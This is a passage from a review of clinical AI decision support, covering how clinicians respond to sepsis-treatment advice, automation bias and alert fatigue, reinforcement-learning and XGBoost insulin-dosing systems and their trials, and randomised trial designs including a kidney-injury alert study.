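Physicians also did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They seem to have rejected these doses because the numbers looked wrong, without much further checking. That is enough to catch an absurd dose, but it would be less useful for catching a dose that is usually reasonable but wrong for a particular patient.

### Advice that clinicians partly follow

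Clinicians can do more than accept or reject a system's advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from past records. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw advice from the AI Clinician's model. The researchers had picked moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

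Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always followed at least part of it. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluid and refusing the vasopressor, changing the amount, or trying fluid first and adding the vasopressor a couple of hours later. One recommended dose was 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". When they disagreed with the advice, several wanted to do an ultrasound or raise the patient's legs to see whether blood pressure responded, tests the model could not perform.

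Clinicians who saw the advice chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who hadn't seen it. A hospital that reported 42% "acceptance" would mostly be counting decisions that clinicians would have made anyway.

### Good on average, worse in complex cases

The 2023 study could not show whether negotiation led to better treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) addressed this by evaluating a different program on past records and then giving its advice to physicians.

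For each four-hour block, the program finds the 100 most similar moments in other patients' records and groups them by treatment. Its twelve options combine four choices about fluid (including drugs that remove it) with three about vasopressors. The program recommends the option whose patients died least often. This method is open to the same confounding as other sepsis policies. On one screen from the experiment, the program advises the physician to stop fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors, a treatment doctors often give to patients already recovering.

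The team used weighted importance sampling to estimate the program's value on 6,928 patients it hadn't learned from. The reward was +15 for a survivor and −15 for a death, with small adjustments for changes in organ function. The program's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the original clinicians'. If the whole gain came from survival, it would amount to about ten fewer deaths per 100 patients, which is more than better dosing is likely to achieve. The estimate probably overstates the average advantage, but the differences between groups of patients are still informative.

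| Patients | Share of all patients | Program's value minus clinicians' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| High organ-failure score | 26% | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |
| Plausible treatments differ widely | 40% | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Many plausible treatments | 16% | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| Abnormal results in at least five categories | 21% | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |

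In the last three groups the estimates favoured the clinicians, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The program's advantage was significantly smaller for patients with widely differing options, and for those with many abnormal results, than for all other patients. Severity alone made almost no difference. The program seems to perform worse for patients whose signs conflict, and clinicians in the team's earlier work had said they most wanted help with such patients.

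The researchers wrote up six such cases from real records. Five sepsis experts, who didn't see the program's advice, scored every possible treatment for each case, and the top-scoring treatments counted as optimal. Between October and December 2025, 228 US critical-care physicians each worked through four to six of the cases. Each physician saw the program's advice on all but one of their cases, in one of three randomly assigned formats.

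| Advice shown | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Their advantage over unaided physicians was not significant (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons), and it was smaller in Sivaraman and colleagues' preregistered analysis, which used the experts' full seven-point scale. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the advice helped.

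The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is more striking. The 31.8% implies that the recommendation was the best choice in about two of the six cases, yet physicians who saw it did no worse than those who didn't. An estimate from past records corresponds to the 31.8%, because it assumes that clinicians follow every recommendation.

### How physicians repaired poor recommendations

To find out how physicians had avoided the poor advice, the team placed each decision on a grid of fluid and vasopressor options. A choice was *adjacent* to the recommendation if it matched on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For example, if the program recommended up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor would be adjacent.

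Physicians chose the exact recommendation 26.8% of the time when they saw it, compared with 8.0% without advice. The increase was similar for good and poor advice, so they accepted some poor recommendations. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to make more choices adjacent to the recommendation (38.8%, up from 25.5%), and these were optimal far more often than choices further away. When the advice was good, adjacent choices fell from 48.7% to 21.3%.

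One of the cases was a woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53 who had received one litre of fluid. Physicians who saw the program's recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to choose to give more fluid and add a vasopressor only if she didn't respond. The program could not have recommended this plan because none of its twelve options was conditional.

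The physicians' comments suggest that a surprising recommendation made some of them reconsider the patient. Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder or re-evaluate the case, and five of those had seen a single recommendation. Physicians who saw several options sometimes found them contradictory. A list of options to avoid could also mislead physicians. When it included a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

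This explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it. The team added the analysis of adjacent choices after collecting the data, and the analysis covers only six patients. In these cases the best treatment was often one step away from the poor recommendation, so physicians who moved partway towards the advice could arrive at the best treatment. If the recommendation were further from the best treatment, the same habit would lead physicians away from that treatment. The participants were mostly academic specialists willing to join a study of AI, and expert ratings are only a proxy for survival.

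Tests of such a system should record the clinician's plan before and after the advice, because a log of accepted and rejected recommendations would list the most useful responses in this experiment as rejections. Advice can also take forms other than a recommendation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 physicians and six care teams and found that other kinds of information, such as what is unusual about a patient or what colleagues did in similar cases, influenced reasoning in different ways.

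### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard, or fail to look for, evidence against it. It raises *a* in the formula. When the wrong answer looks reasonable, the effect can be much larger than in the mannequin study. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced readers' from 80% to 20%.

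Training does not seem to stop clinicians from relying too much on a system's advice. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could ignore the chatbot's suggestions, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given error-free suggestions.

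A common proposal is to make clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system they had been told was 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy over the four successive sets of ten recordings was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0%.

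Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% in the last block, where every suggestion was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so they must have chosen the suggested one 42% of the time. Half of the participants judged each recording before seeing the suggestion. Their first judgements stayed about as accurate as before, but they became less confident in them. In the last block, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for participants who saw the suggestion first. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse.

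In the first block, participants made the opposite error. They scored 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time, so they must have overruled some good advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, from October 2026, indicates how much accuracy clinicians can lose this way. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted the AI's 79% of the time. They were right in 96% of the cases where they accepted it and 32% of those where they rejected it. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones.

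These are all diagnostic tasks with a known answer. In sepsis, no one can tell a doctor the next day whether a dose was right, so learning when to trust the system is harder.

### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* leads clinicians to dismiss good advice because they see too many useless alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* defines it as a rise in overrides together with a shift from deliberate to quick, habitual processing. Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, and once overriding becomes a habit, clinicians may miss the few alerts that matter.

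A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, however. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. A study of warnings about painkillers, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, found that each additional alert made an override more likely. Fatigue could explain this, but many of the patients may already have been taking the drug without trouble.

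A treatment policy that issues a recommendation for each patient every four hours would make 120 a day in a 20-bed unit, and most would probably match what staff were already doing. Showing only the disagreements would reduce the number, but some clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study said that once they trusted the system, they would want to see when it agreed with them, as confirmation.

### Whether oversight weakens with long use

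Clinicians are likely to become less watchful over months of use. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns of a *vigilance decrement*, in which people who monitor a system that rarely fails stop noticing when it does. Research on visual search has similarly found that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this also happens to trained radiologists and is hard to correct.

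There is little direct evidence from long-term use in medicine. The best-known recent study, by Budzyń and colleagues, examined doctors' skill without AI. Zhou (2025) reviews it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. In colonoscopies performed without the tool, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. If the decline is real, doctors may gradually lose the independent judgement they need to correct a system. But the patients in the two periods differed in sex and sedation, and Zhou thinks other differences probably remain even after adjustment. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel.

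*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya were sceptical of an AI adviser at first but came to trust it more with training and improvements to the tool. They may have learned when the adviser was right, or they may have stopped checking it, and interviews can't distinguish between the two. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, says that less is known about how the quality of oversight changes with continued use. The sepsis experiments lasted no more than one session per physician, so they provide no evidence on this question.

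### How much protection a clinician provides

BMJ (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs for errors before anyone acts on them. It objects that this adds work for people already short of time and attention. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued that human vigilance is too unreliable to catch AI errors and that designers should build systems that support it.

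The sepsis studies reasonably support the case for clinical review. Physicians stopped most of the extreme doses and turned some poor recommendations into good treatment. They can also examine the patient and talk to the family, which lets them catch errors that recorded data would not reveal. The sceptics' case is stronger for rare, plausible errors, because the high stopping rate comes from an experiment in which errors were frequent and obvious.

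If clinicians accept more of a program's unsafe advice as it improves, the harm from that advice falls by less than the error rate does. Suppose a new version makes 10 unsafe recommendations per 1,000 instead of 50, and clinicians, who now seldom see an error, accept 80% of them instead of 20%. The number of patients harmed by accepted advice falls only from 10 to 8. Total harm could still fall by more, since clinicians who trust the program will also reject good advice less often. But nearly all the protection would then come from the program's accuracy, so its developers should not estimate the risk to patients by multiplying a low error rate by the 17% acceptance rate from the mannequin study.

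Clinicians are most reliable at catching absurd doses, which fixed rules could also block. Such rules couldn't recognise that a normal dose is wrong for a frail patient, so a hospital needs an attentive clinician to catch that kind of error.

A pilot on live patients is unlikely to measure how attentive clinicians are. If one recommendation in 500 is unsafe, 1,000 recommendations will contain about two, too few to estimate how often clinicians accept unsafe advice. Researchers can plant errors in simulated cases, as the mannequin study did, and should include subtle ones. But if they plant enough to get a precise estimate in a short session, errors are no longer rare, and the physicians will probably be more alert than they would be on the ward.

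## Insulin dosing on hospital wards, from records to a randomised trial

Learned policies for insulin have advanced further in testing than those for sepsis. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, took one policy, RL-DITR, from past records to a small trial on hospital patients in Shanghai. A second system from the same hospital, iNCDSS, reached a randomised trial. Both systems only advise doctors, who prescribe the injections, unlike pumps that dose automatically. The patients have type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin and may eventually make too little of it.

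### A policy trained inside a model of the patient

The records for RL-DITR covered 12,981 inpatients and 119,941 treatment days between 2013 and 2021. The team divided each day into seven periods: before and after each meal, and bedtime. They then trained two neural networks. The *patient model* takes a patient's record so far and a proposed dose, and predicts the next glucose reading and whether it will fall between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. The *policy model* chooses the dose, from 1 to 40 units. The policy practises on the patient model in a loop:

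1. The patient model condenses a real patient's record into a starting state.
2. The policy proposes a dose for the next period.
3. The patient model predicts the patient's next state and the reward.
4. The two networks repeat steps 2 and 3 for the periods that follow.
5. The training algorithm makes doses that led to a high total reward more likely.

This practice is only one part of the training. The quantity that the algorithm tries to minimise is

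L = L(recorded) + L(simulated) + L(imitation)

The first term favours doses that preceded good glucose readings in the real records, and the second does the same for the simulated courses. The third grows as the policy's doses move away from those the clinicians gave. All three have equal weight.

The reward depends only on glucose and comes from a standard risk index that *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) also uses. With that paper's form of the index, the reward peaks at 1 for a reading of about 6.2 mmol/L and falls to 0 at 10.0 and to −1 at about 12.1. Wang and colleagues also set it to −1 for every reading below 3.9. The policy therefore receives the same penalty for a harmless dip to 3.8 as for a dangerous fall to 2.0, and no greater penalty than for a high reading of 12.5. The reward does not train the policy to avoid severe lows more than mild ones, so any such caution has to come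 from imitating clinicians.

### What a 2 mmol/L error does to the policy

The patient model's forecasts of glucose up to a day ahead were wrong by an average of 2.13 mmol/L in the internal test and 2.28 in the external one. The target band is only 6.1 mmol/L wide. If the model forecasts 6.0, an error of average size puts the true value at about 3.9, on the edge of hypoglycaemia, or 8.1, a comfortable reading. The correlation between forecast and actual glucose was about 0.7, so the forecasts accounted for roughly half of the variation.

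Random errors of this size would slow the training but not necessarily spoil it, since they partly cancel over thousands of patients. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the algorithm searches for doses with a high *predicted* reward, and the model will overestimate the reward for some of those. Suppose the model underestimates how strongly 12 units lowers glucose in frail patients. It predicts a glucose of 6.5 and a reward close to 1, so the policy learns to give 12 units, and the real patients' glucose drops to 3.5.

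The accuracy test could easily miss such an error, because it used the doses that clinicians had chosen. Clinicians give more insulin to patients whose glucose is running high. A model can therefore forecast well by treating a large dose as a sign of high glucose, and still be wrong about the effect of changing the dose. The same weakness applies to the strong correlation between the model's predicted rewards and the patients' actual time in the target band (0.80 and 0.73 in the two tests), which Wang and colleagues use partly to justify training on the model.

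The imitation term limits the effect of errors in the patient model by keeping the policy close to what clinicians did. On past records, the policy's daily doses differed from the clinicians' by only 1.10 units on average, so it seldom chose doses far from any in the model's data. But staying this close to the clinicians also leaves the policy less room to improve on them.

The team also compared RL-DITR with the fixed rules in treatment guidelines, such as adding 4 units of long-acting insulin if glucose before breakfast is 140 to 179 mg/dL. RL-DITR's doses were closer than the rules' doses to what clinicians gave. This shows that clinicians don't follow the rules exactly, but it doesn't show whether patients would do worse if they did.

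### Expert review and use at the bedside

The team first compared the program with doctors using 80 treatment days from 40 past patients, with 226 insulin doses to decide. Fifteen physicians and the program each chose doses, and three endocrinologists with at least 15 years' experience agreed on reference doses.

| Who chose the dose | Average difference from the panel's dose |
|---|---|
| Junior physicians (1 to 3 years' experience) | 1.46 units |
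| Intermediate physicians (4 to 7 years) | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Senior physicians (8 to 20 years) | 0.95 units |

The program's lead over the intermediate physicians is 0.09 units, the same size as the uncertainty Wang and colleagues report for the program's score. An average can also hide the doses that matter most for safety, since one dose 12 units too high and nine perfect ones give an average error of 1.2 units. The team's other measure, which is more informative here, counts a dose as agreeing if it changed in the same direction as the panel's and came within 20% of it. By that standard, 184 of the program's doses agreed and 42 did not.

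The panel came from Zhongshan Hospital, one of the two hospitals whose records were used to train the program. A low error therefore partly measures how well the program had learned local practice.

The next review used patients from a non-teaching hospital that had played no part in development. Experts compared the program's plan with the treating physician's in 40 cases without knowing which was which, which removed any prejudice for or against a machine. They rated the two about equally for effectiveness, safety and acceptability. When they had to pick one, they chose the program's plan 64.2% of the time, and their preference was stable, at 65.8%, when they repeated the exercise at least two weeks later. The review measured only the experts' opinions, because no patient had received the program's doses.

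That changed in May 2022, when three endocrinologists at Zhongshan reviewed 40 consecutive plans for 20 current patients and used the ones they accepted. Wang and colleagues describe no silent run before this, so bedside use was also the program's first reported test on live data. The physicians initially found about 70% of the plans acceptable. They repeated the review after using the system for more than two weeks, and adoption rose to 77.5%. The team interprets the rise as growing trust. Because the review was the same, the rise presumably came more from a change in the physicians than in the advice, and we can't tell from the figures whether the newly accepted plans were good.

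### Sixteen patients without a control group

Between June and October 2022, 16 inpatients received insulin doses recommended by RL-DITR for up to five days. Physicians reviewed the recommendations twice a day and adopted 90.2% of them. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 3.9 mmol/L went from 1.2% to 1.3%, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

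The trial was the first stage in which the program had to respond, on the second day, to the effects of doses it had recommended on the first. The past records showed it only the effects of clinicians' doses.

However, the program may not have caused the fall in glucose. These patients were in hospital because their glucose was badly controlled, and readings that are unusually high at the start of a study tend to fall afterwards. The standard hospital meals they were eating could also have lowered their glucose. Most importantly, ward staff would have adjusted their insulin every day even without the program.

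To work out how many patients they needed, the team estimated from earlier studies and the hospital's past patients that clinicians would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, from a starting level of 11. Mean glucose in the trial also fell by 2.5 mmol/L. If the estimate was right, RL-DITR did about as well as ordinary care at Zhongshan, but only a control group treated at the same time could have shown whether it did somewhat better or worse.

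### iNCDSS is a different algorithm

The randomised trial tested iNCDSS, which was not developed from RL-DITR, although both trials came from the same hospital and several of the same people ran them. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, trace iNCDSS to an earlier system that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, had built from the records of 3,275 patients. That system uses XGBoost, which adds together the predictions of many small decision trees. It learned to predict insulin doses from past prescriptions, with no reward and no simulated patient. The randomised trial also began first, in October 2021, almost nine months before the RL-DITR trial.

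| | RL-DITR trial | First iNCDSS study | Randomised iNCDSS trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the program learned | Rewards and imitation | Prediction of doses | Prediction of doses |
| Patients | 16 | 23 | 149, of whom 75 had the system |
| Length | Up to 5 days | 7 days | 5 days |
| Comparison group | None | None | Senior physicians |
| Advice adopted | 90.2% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Result | Glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | Glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L | Time in range 76.4%, against 73.6% |

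iNCDSS is still a learned treatment policy, but its success is evidence for careful imitation of doctors and says little about reinforcement learning. RL-DITR itself appears to have had no randomised trial. A systematic review from October 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, warns more generally that "AI-assisted" covers very different methods.

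ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Insulin Titration System* lists the first iNCDSS study as a randomised trial of 44 patients with a physician-treated group, but Chen and colleagues describe 23 patients and no comparison group. They found that glucose fell by 3.4 mmol/L, a result open to the same doubts as RL-DITR's.

### What noninferiority means in the iNCDSS trial

Ying and colleagues randomly assigned 149 patients at three Shanghai hospitals to iNCDSS or to senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience. The patients didn't know which group they were in. Each wore a glucose sensor for five days, and neither patients nor doctors used its readings to choose treatment.

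A hospital might want the program even if it only matched a senior specialist, since it saves time and specialists are scarce. The trial therefore tested whether the program was nearly as good, rather than better. No trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal, so the team set a *noninferiority margin*, the largest shortfall they would tolerate, of 6 percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The program would pass if the whole 95% interval for the difference lay above −6.

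Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in range, against 73.6% in the physician group. The difference, adjusted for hospital and initial glucose control, was 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. In the worst plausible case, iNCDSS reduces time in range by 2.7 points, or 39 minutes a day, which is within the margin. The interval also includes zero, so the trial did not show that iNCDSS was better. The other rows in this table are invented to show other possible results.

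| Interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2.7 to 8.0 (the actual result) | Noninferior, but not shown to be better |
| 1 to 11 | Noninferior, and better |
| −8 to 3 | Undecided, because a shortfall of more than 6 is still plausible |
| −15 to −7 | Worse by more than the margin |

The trial had less room for error than its comfortable result suggests. The team had expected time in range to vary between patients with a standard deviation of 12 points, but it was between 16 and 17, so the confidence interval extended more than 5 points either side of the estimate. If iNCDSS patients had spent one point less time in range than the others, the lower end would have fallen below −6 and the trial would have been inconclusive. With that much variation, a program exactly as good as the doctors would have passed only about 58% of the time, instead of the planned 80%.

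The value of a noninferiority result also depends on how good the comparison treatment is, since a program can easily match poor care. Here the comparison was respectable, as the physicians' 73.6% exceeds the 70% that guidelines recommend for most adults.

The remaining results add little. Glucose before breakfast was lower with iNCDSS (131 mg/dL against 142, p = 0.04), but the team compared more than a dozen measures, and one result of that strength could easily arise by chance. Patients in the iNCDSS group also received less insulin, but the difference disappeared once the team adjusted for patients' starting doses. Nobody in either group had severely low blood glucose, though 75 patients over five days are too few to rule out a rare case.

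### Eight rejections in 760

Physicians reviewed each iNCDSS recommendation on their morning round and could change it. They adopted 752 of 760 (about 99%), so the trial tested very nearly the program's own policy, with an endocrinologist checking it daily.

This doesn't show that a hospital could drop the physician's check, because nobody knows what would have happened if nurses had given those eight doses. If even one would have caused severe hypoglycaemia, the clean safety result depended on the physician who stopped that dose.

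The adoption rate may have been high because the advice was good enough that an endocrinologist rarely saw a reason to alter it, which is plausible for a program that learned from endocrinologists' prescriptions, or because physicians accepted it without checking. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because none of its advice was known to be wrong. A study described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Explainable Insulin Decision Making System to Assist Physicians in Diabetes Management* could better distinguish them, because it will include deliberately faulty advice in some of the cases that 48 participating doctors assess. According to MedPath's *Explainable Insulin Decision Making System*, the investigators will measure how far each doctor's final dose is from an expert's and how confident the doctor feels.

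### The patients left out

Both systems were tested on patients who were fairly easy to treat. The iNCDSS trial enrolled people admitted to endocrinology wards specifically for glucose control. It excluded anyone who had acute complications of diabetes, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, or a severe infection, or who was due for surgery. The registry record for the RL-DITR trial, which Syfrah reproduces, lists very similar exclusions. RL-DITR's developers had also removed patients on steroids from the training data.

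Insulin is hardest to dose correctly in these patients. Infection and steroids raise glucose, often abruptly, while failing kidneys clear insulin slowly, so an ordinary dose can last too long. A hospital that installed iNCDSS on every ward would use it mostly on patients unlike those in the trial.

In *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes*, Ying, Li and Chen (2025), who worked on both systems, call current evaluations of such models inadequate and recommend validating them step by step. Their hospital has started the next step, a randomised trial for 140 patients outside endocrinology, described in ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*. The trial began in April 2024 and was still listed as recruiting in mid-2026. It takes place on harder wards but keeps many of the earlier exclusions, including severe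 kidney disease, infection and all but low doses of steroids. It also excludes anyone with a history of severe or repeated hypoglycaemia, whom an unsafe dose would be most likely to hurt.

### Why insulin reached trials before sepsis

Insulin decisions leave a cleaner record than sepsis treatment does. A nurse measures glucose, and someone then chooses a dose. Frost and Harris built their public dataset around this sequence. It contains 376,310 decisions from 12,209 intensive-care patients, and it links each decision to a glucose reading and to any change in the insulin drip within the next half hour. The standard sepsis datasets have no such decision point and instead divide each stay into four-hour blocks. Frost and Harris acknowledge that unrecorded reasons for treatment still affect insulin data.

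An insulin trial can also measure its outcome with far fewer patients. The Shanghai patients had several finger-prick readings a day as well as a sensor, so five days produced a precise figure for each patient, and the team planned for only 142 patients. A sepsis trial gets one outcome per patient, alive or dead, and would need about 2,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 25% to 20%.

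Ward staff can also correct a mistake by giving sugar if glucose drops and reducing the next dose. This makes it easier to justify letting a program advise on live patients. In sepsis, staff can turn down a vasopressor within minutes, but they can't quickly remove fluid that has seeped into the tissues.

Speed and reversibility are only part of the explanation. Doctors also accept time in range as a goal of treatment in diabetes, whereas raising blood pressure to a higher target has not reliably saved lives in sepsis. A sepsis trial that measured only blood pressure would convince few people, even though blood pressure also responds quickly and monitors measure it more often than staff measure glucose.

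The review by Frost and colleagues found two prospective trials besides RL-DITR's, and both fit this account. One adjusted electrical brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease, and the other guided treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. In both, the effects of a poor choice should show up fairly soon, and staff can change the treatment.

*A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024) found that a different learning-based system, which helped physicians set mealtime doses, was also noninferior to physicians' care. FindATrial's *AI-guided insulin dosing for hospitalized adults with type 2 diabetes* lists a planned trial in Guangzhou with 400 inpatients on insulin pumps.

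Glucose is a convenient outcome, but the harm from high glucose builds up over years, so a five-day trial can't show whether a program prevents any of it. The goal itself is less settled for critically ill patients, and Frost and Harris note that the best approach to glucose control is still unclear for different groups of them. A program could keep these patients in range more of the time without improving their chances of survival.

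## What randomised trials reveal that earlier stages cannot

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment, so doctors' reasons for choosing who gets it, recorded or not, can't explain a difference in outcomes between the groups. In the invented records used earlier to illustrate confounding, a helpful drug looked harmful because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. If a coin had assigned the same 1,000 patients, each group would have had about 250 mild and 250 severe cases, and the death rates would have been about 24% with the drug and 30% without it. This comparison would have been correct even if nobody had recorded severity. Chance can still cause some difference between the groups, but statisticians can calculate its likely size. Here the 95% interval for the reduction in the death rate would run from about 0.5 to 11.5 percentage points.

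A randomised trial of an advisory system tests the whole intervention, including the doses, the alerts, the extra minutes at a screen and any automation bias. Researchers normally analyse patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if their clinicians ignored the system, a practice called *intention to treat*. The trial therefore measures the effect of installing the system, which is what a hospital considering it needs to know. However, it can find harm without revealing which part of the intervention caused it.

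### Patients, clinicians, wards or weeks

The simplest design randomises patients, so a clinician sees the program's advice for some patients and not for others. But clinicians may apply what they learn from the advice to the other patients too. If a sepsis program keeps advising a doctor to start vasopressors earlier, for example, the doctor may begin to do so for everyone. This *contamination* makes the control group more like the treated group and hides part of the program's effect.

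Suppose a program would lower mortality from 25% to 20%, and doctors carry half of the improvement over to their control patients. Mortality in the control group falls to 22.5%, and the trial measures a benefit of 2.5 points instead of 5. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. A trial of that size would still underestimate the benefit by half, because extra patients reduce random error but not bias.

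| What chance assigns | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient | Needs the fewest patients | Clinicians treat patients in both groups |
| Each clinician | Each clinician works in one way throughout | Several clinicians treat the same patient |
| Each ward or hospital | Colleagues all have the system or all lack it | Needs more patients, and a few wards may differ by chance |
| Each week or month on a ward | Compares the ward with itself | Staff remember the advice after the system is off |
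| The order in which wards start (a *stepped wedge*) | Every ward gets the system in the end | Most comparison patients come from earlier months |

A trial that randomises wards needs more patients than one that randomises individuals, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits, so each adds less new information. The usual multiplier for the sample size is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of patients on the same ward. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.02, the multiplier is about 3. A sepsis trial that needed 2,200 individually randomised patients would need about 6,600 if it randomised wards.

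### An accurate kidney alert with no overall benefit

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which hospital staff often miss. Many hospitals installed alerts for it, assuming that earlier recognition would help. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* includes ten studies without randomisation, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients. In a before-and-after comparison of 64,512 patients, mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4%, but such a comparison can't separate the alert's effect from that of other changes over the same period.

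Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The alert followed a fixed rule based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the patient's chart, and it linked to a menu of tests. For control patients, the software generated the alert but did not display it.

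The team randomised patients because many clinicians share the care of each one. For half of the patients, the alerts reached at least seven clinicians. The team enlarged the sample by 20% to allow for contamination between the groups, which makes up for a loss of only about 9% of the effect. They also checked whether the difference between the groups shrank as clinicians gained experience with the alerts, and found no sign that it did.

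| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury documented | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Worsening injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days, all hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Death within 14 days, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Death within 14 days, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

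The alert wrongly identified only 11 of the 6,030 patients as having the condition, all because of laboratory errors. Staff noticed the alerts and slightly changed what they did, but patients as a whole did no better. A silent run would have confirmed that the alert was accurate, but it would not have shown that using it failed to improve outcomes overall.

The deaths in the two non-teaching hospitals are harder to interpret. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.003), and it shrank only partly when the team adjusted for how ill the patients were. The 8.6% death rate in the control group also matched those hospitals' rate from before the trial, so it wasn't unusually low. But the gap rests on 92 deaths among 765 patients, and the team chose to separate teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results, which the p-value doesn't account for. Since the two groups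 had equal death rates overall, a clearly higher rate than the control group's in some hospitals had to be offset by a lower one in the others.

Wilson and colleagues checked whether fluids, drugs, specialist consultations or the number of other alerts explained the deaths, and none did. They suggest that the alert may have distracted doctors from something more important or led them to act needlessly. They call the finding hypothesis-generating, which seems right, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". The ethics boards had waived patients' consent on that assumption. Festor and colleagues go further and cite the trial as an example of an alert worsening outcomes. The evidence supports concern about some hospitals but doesn't establish that the alert caused harm.

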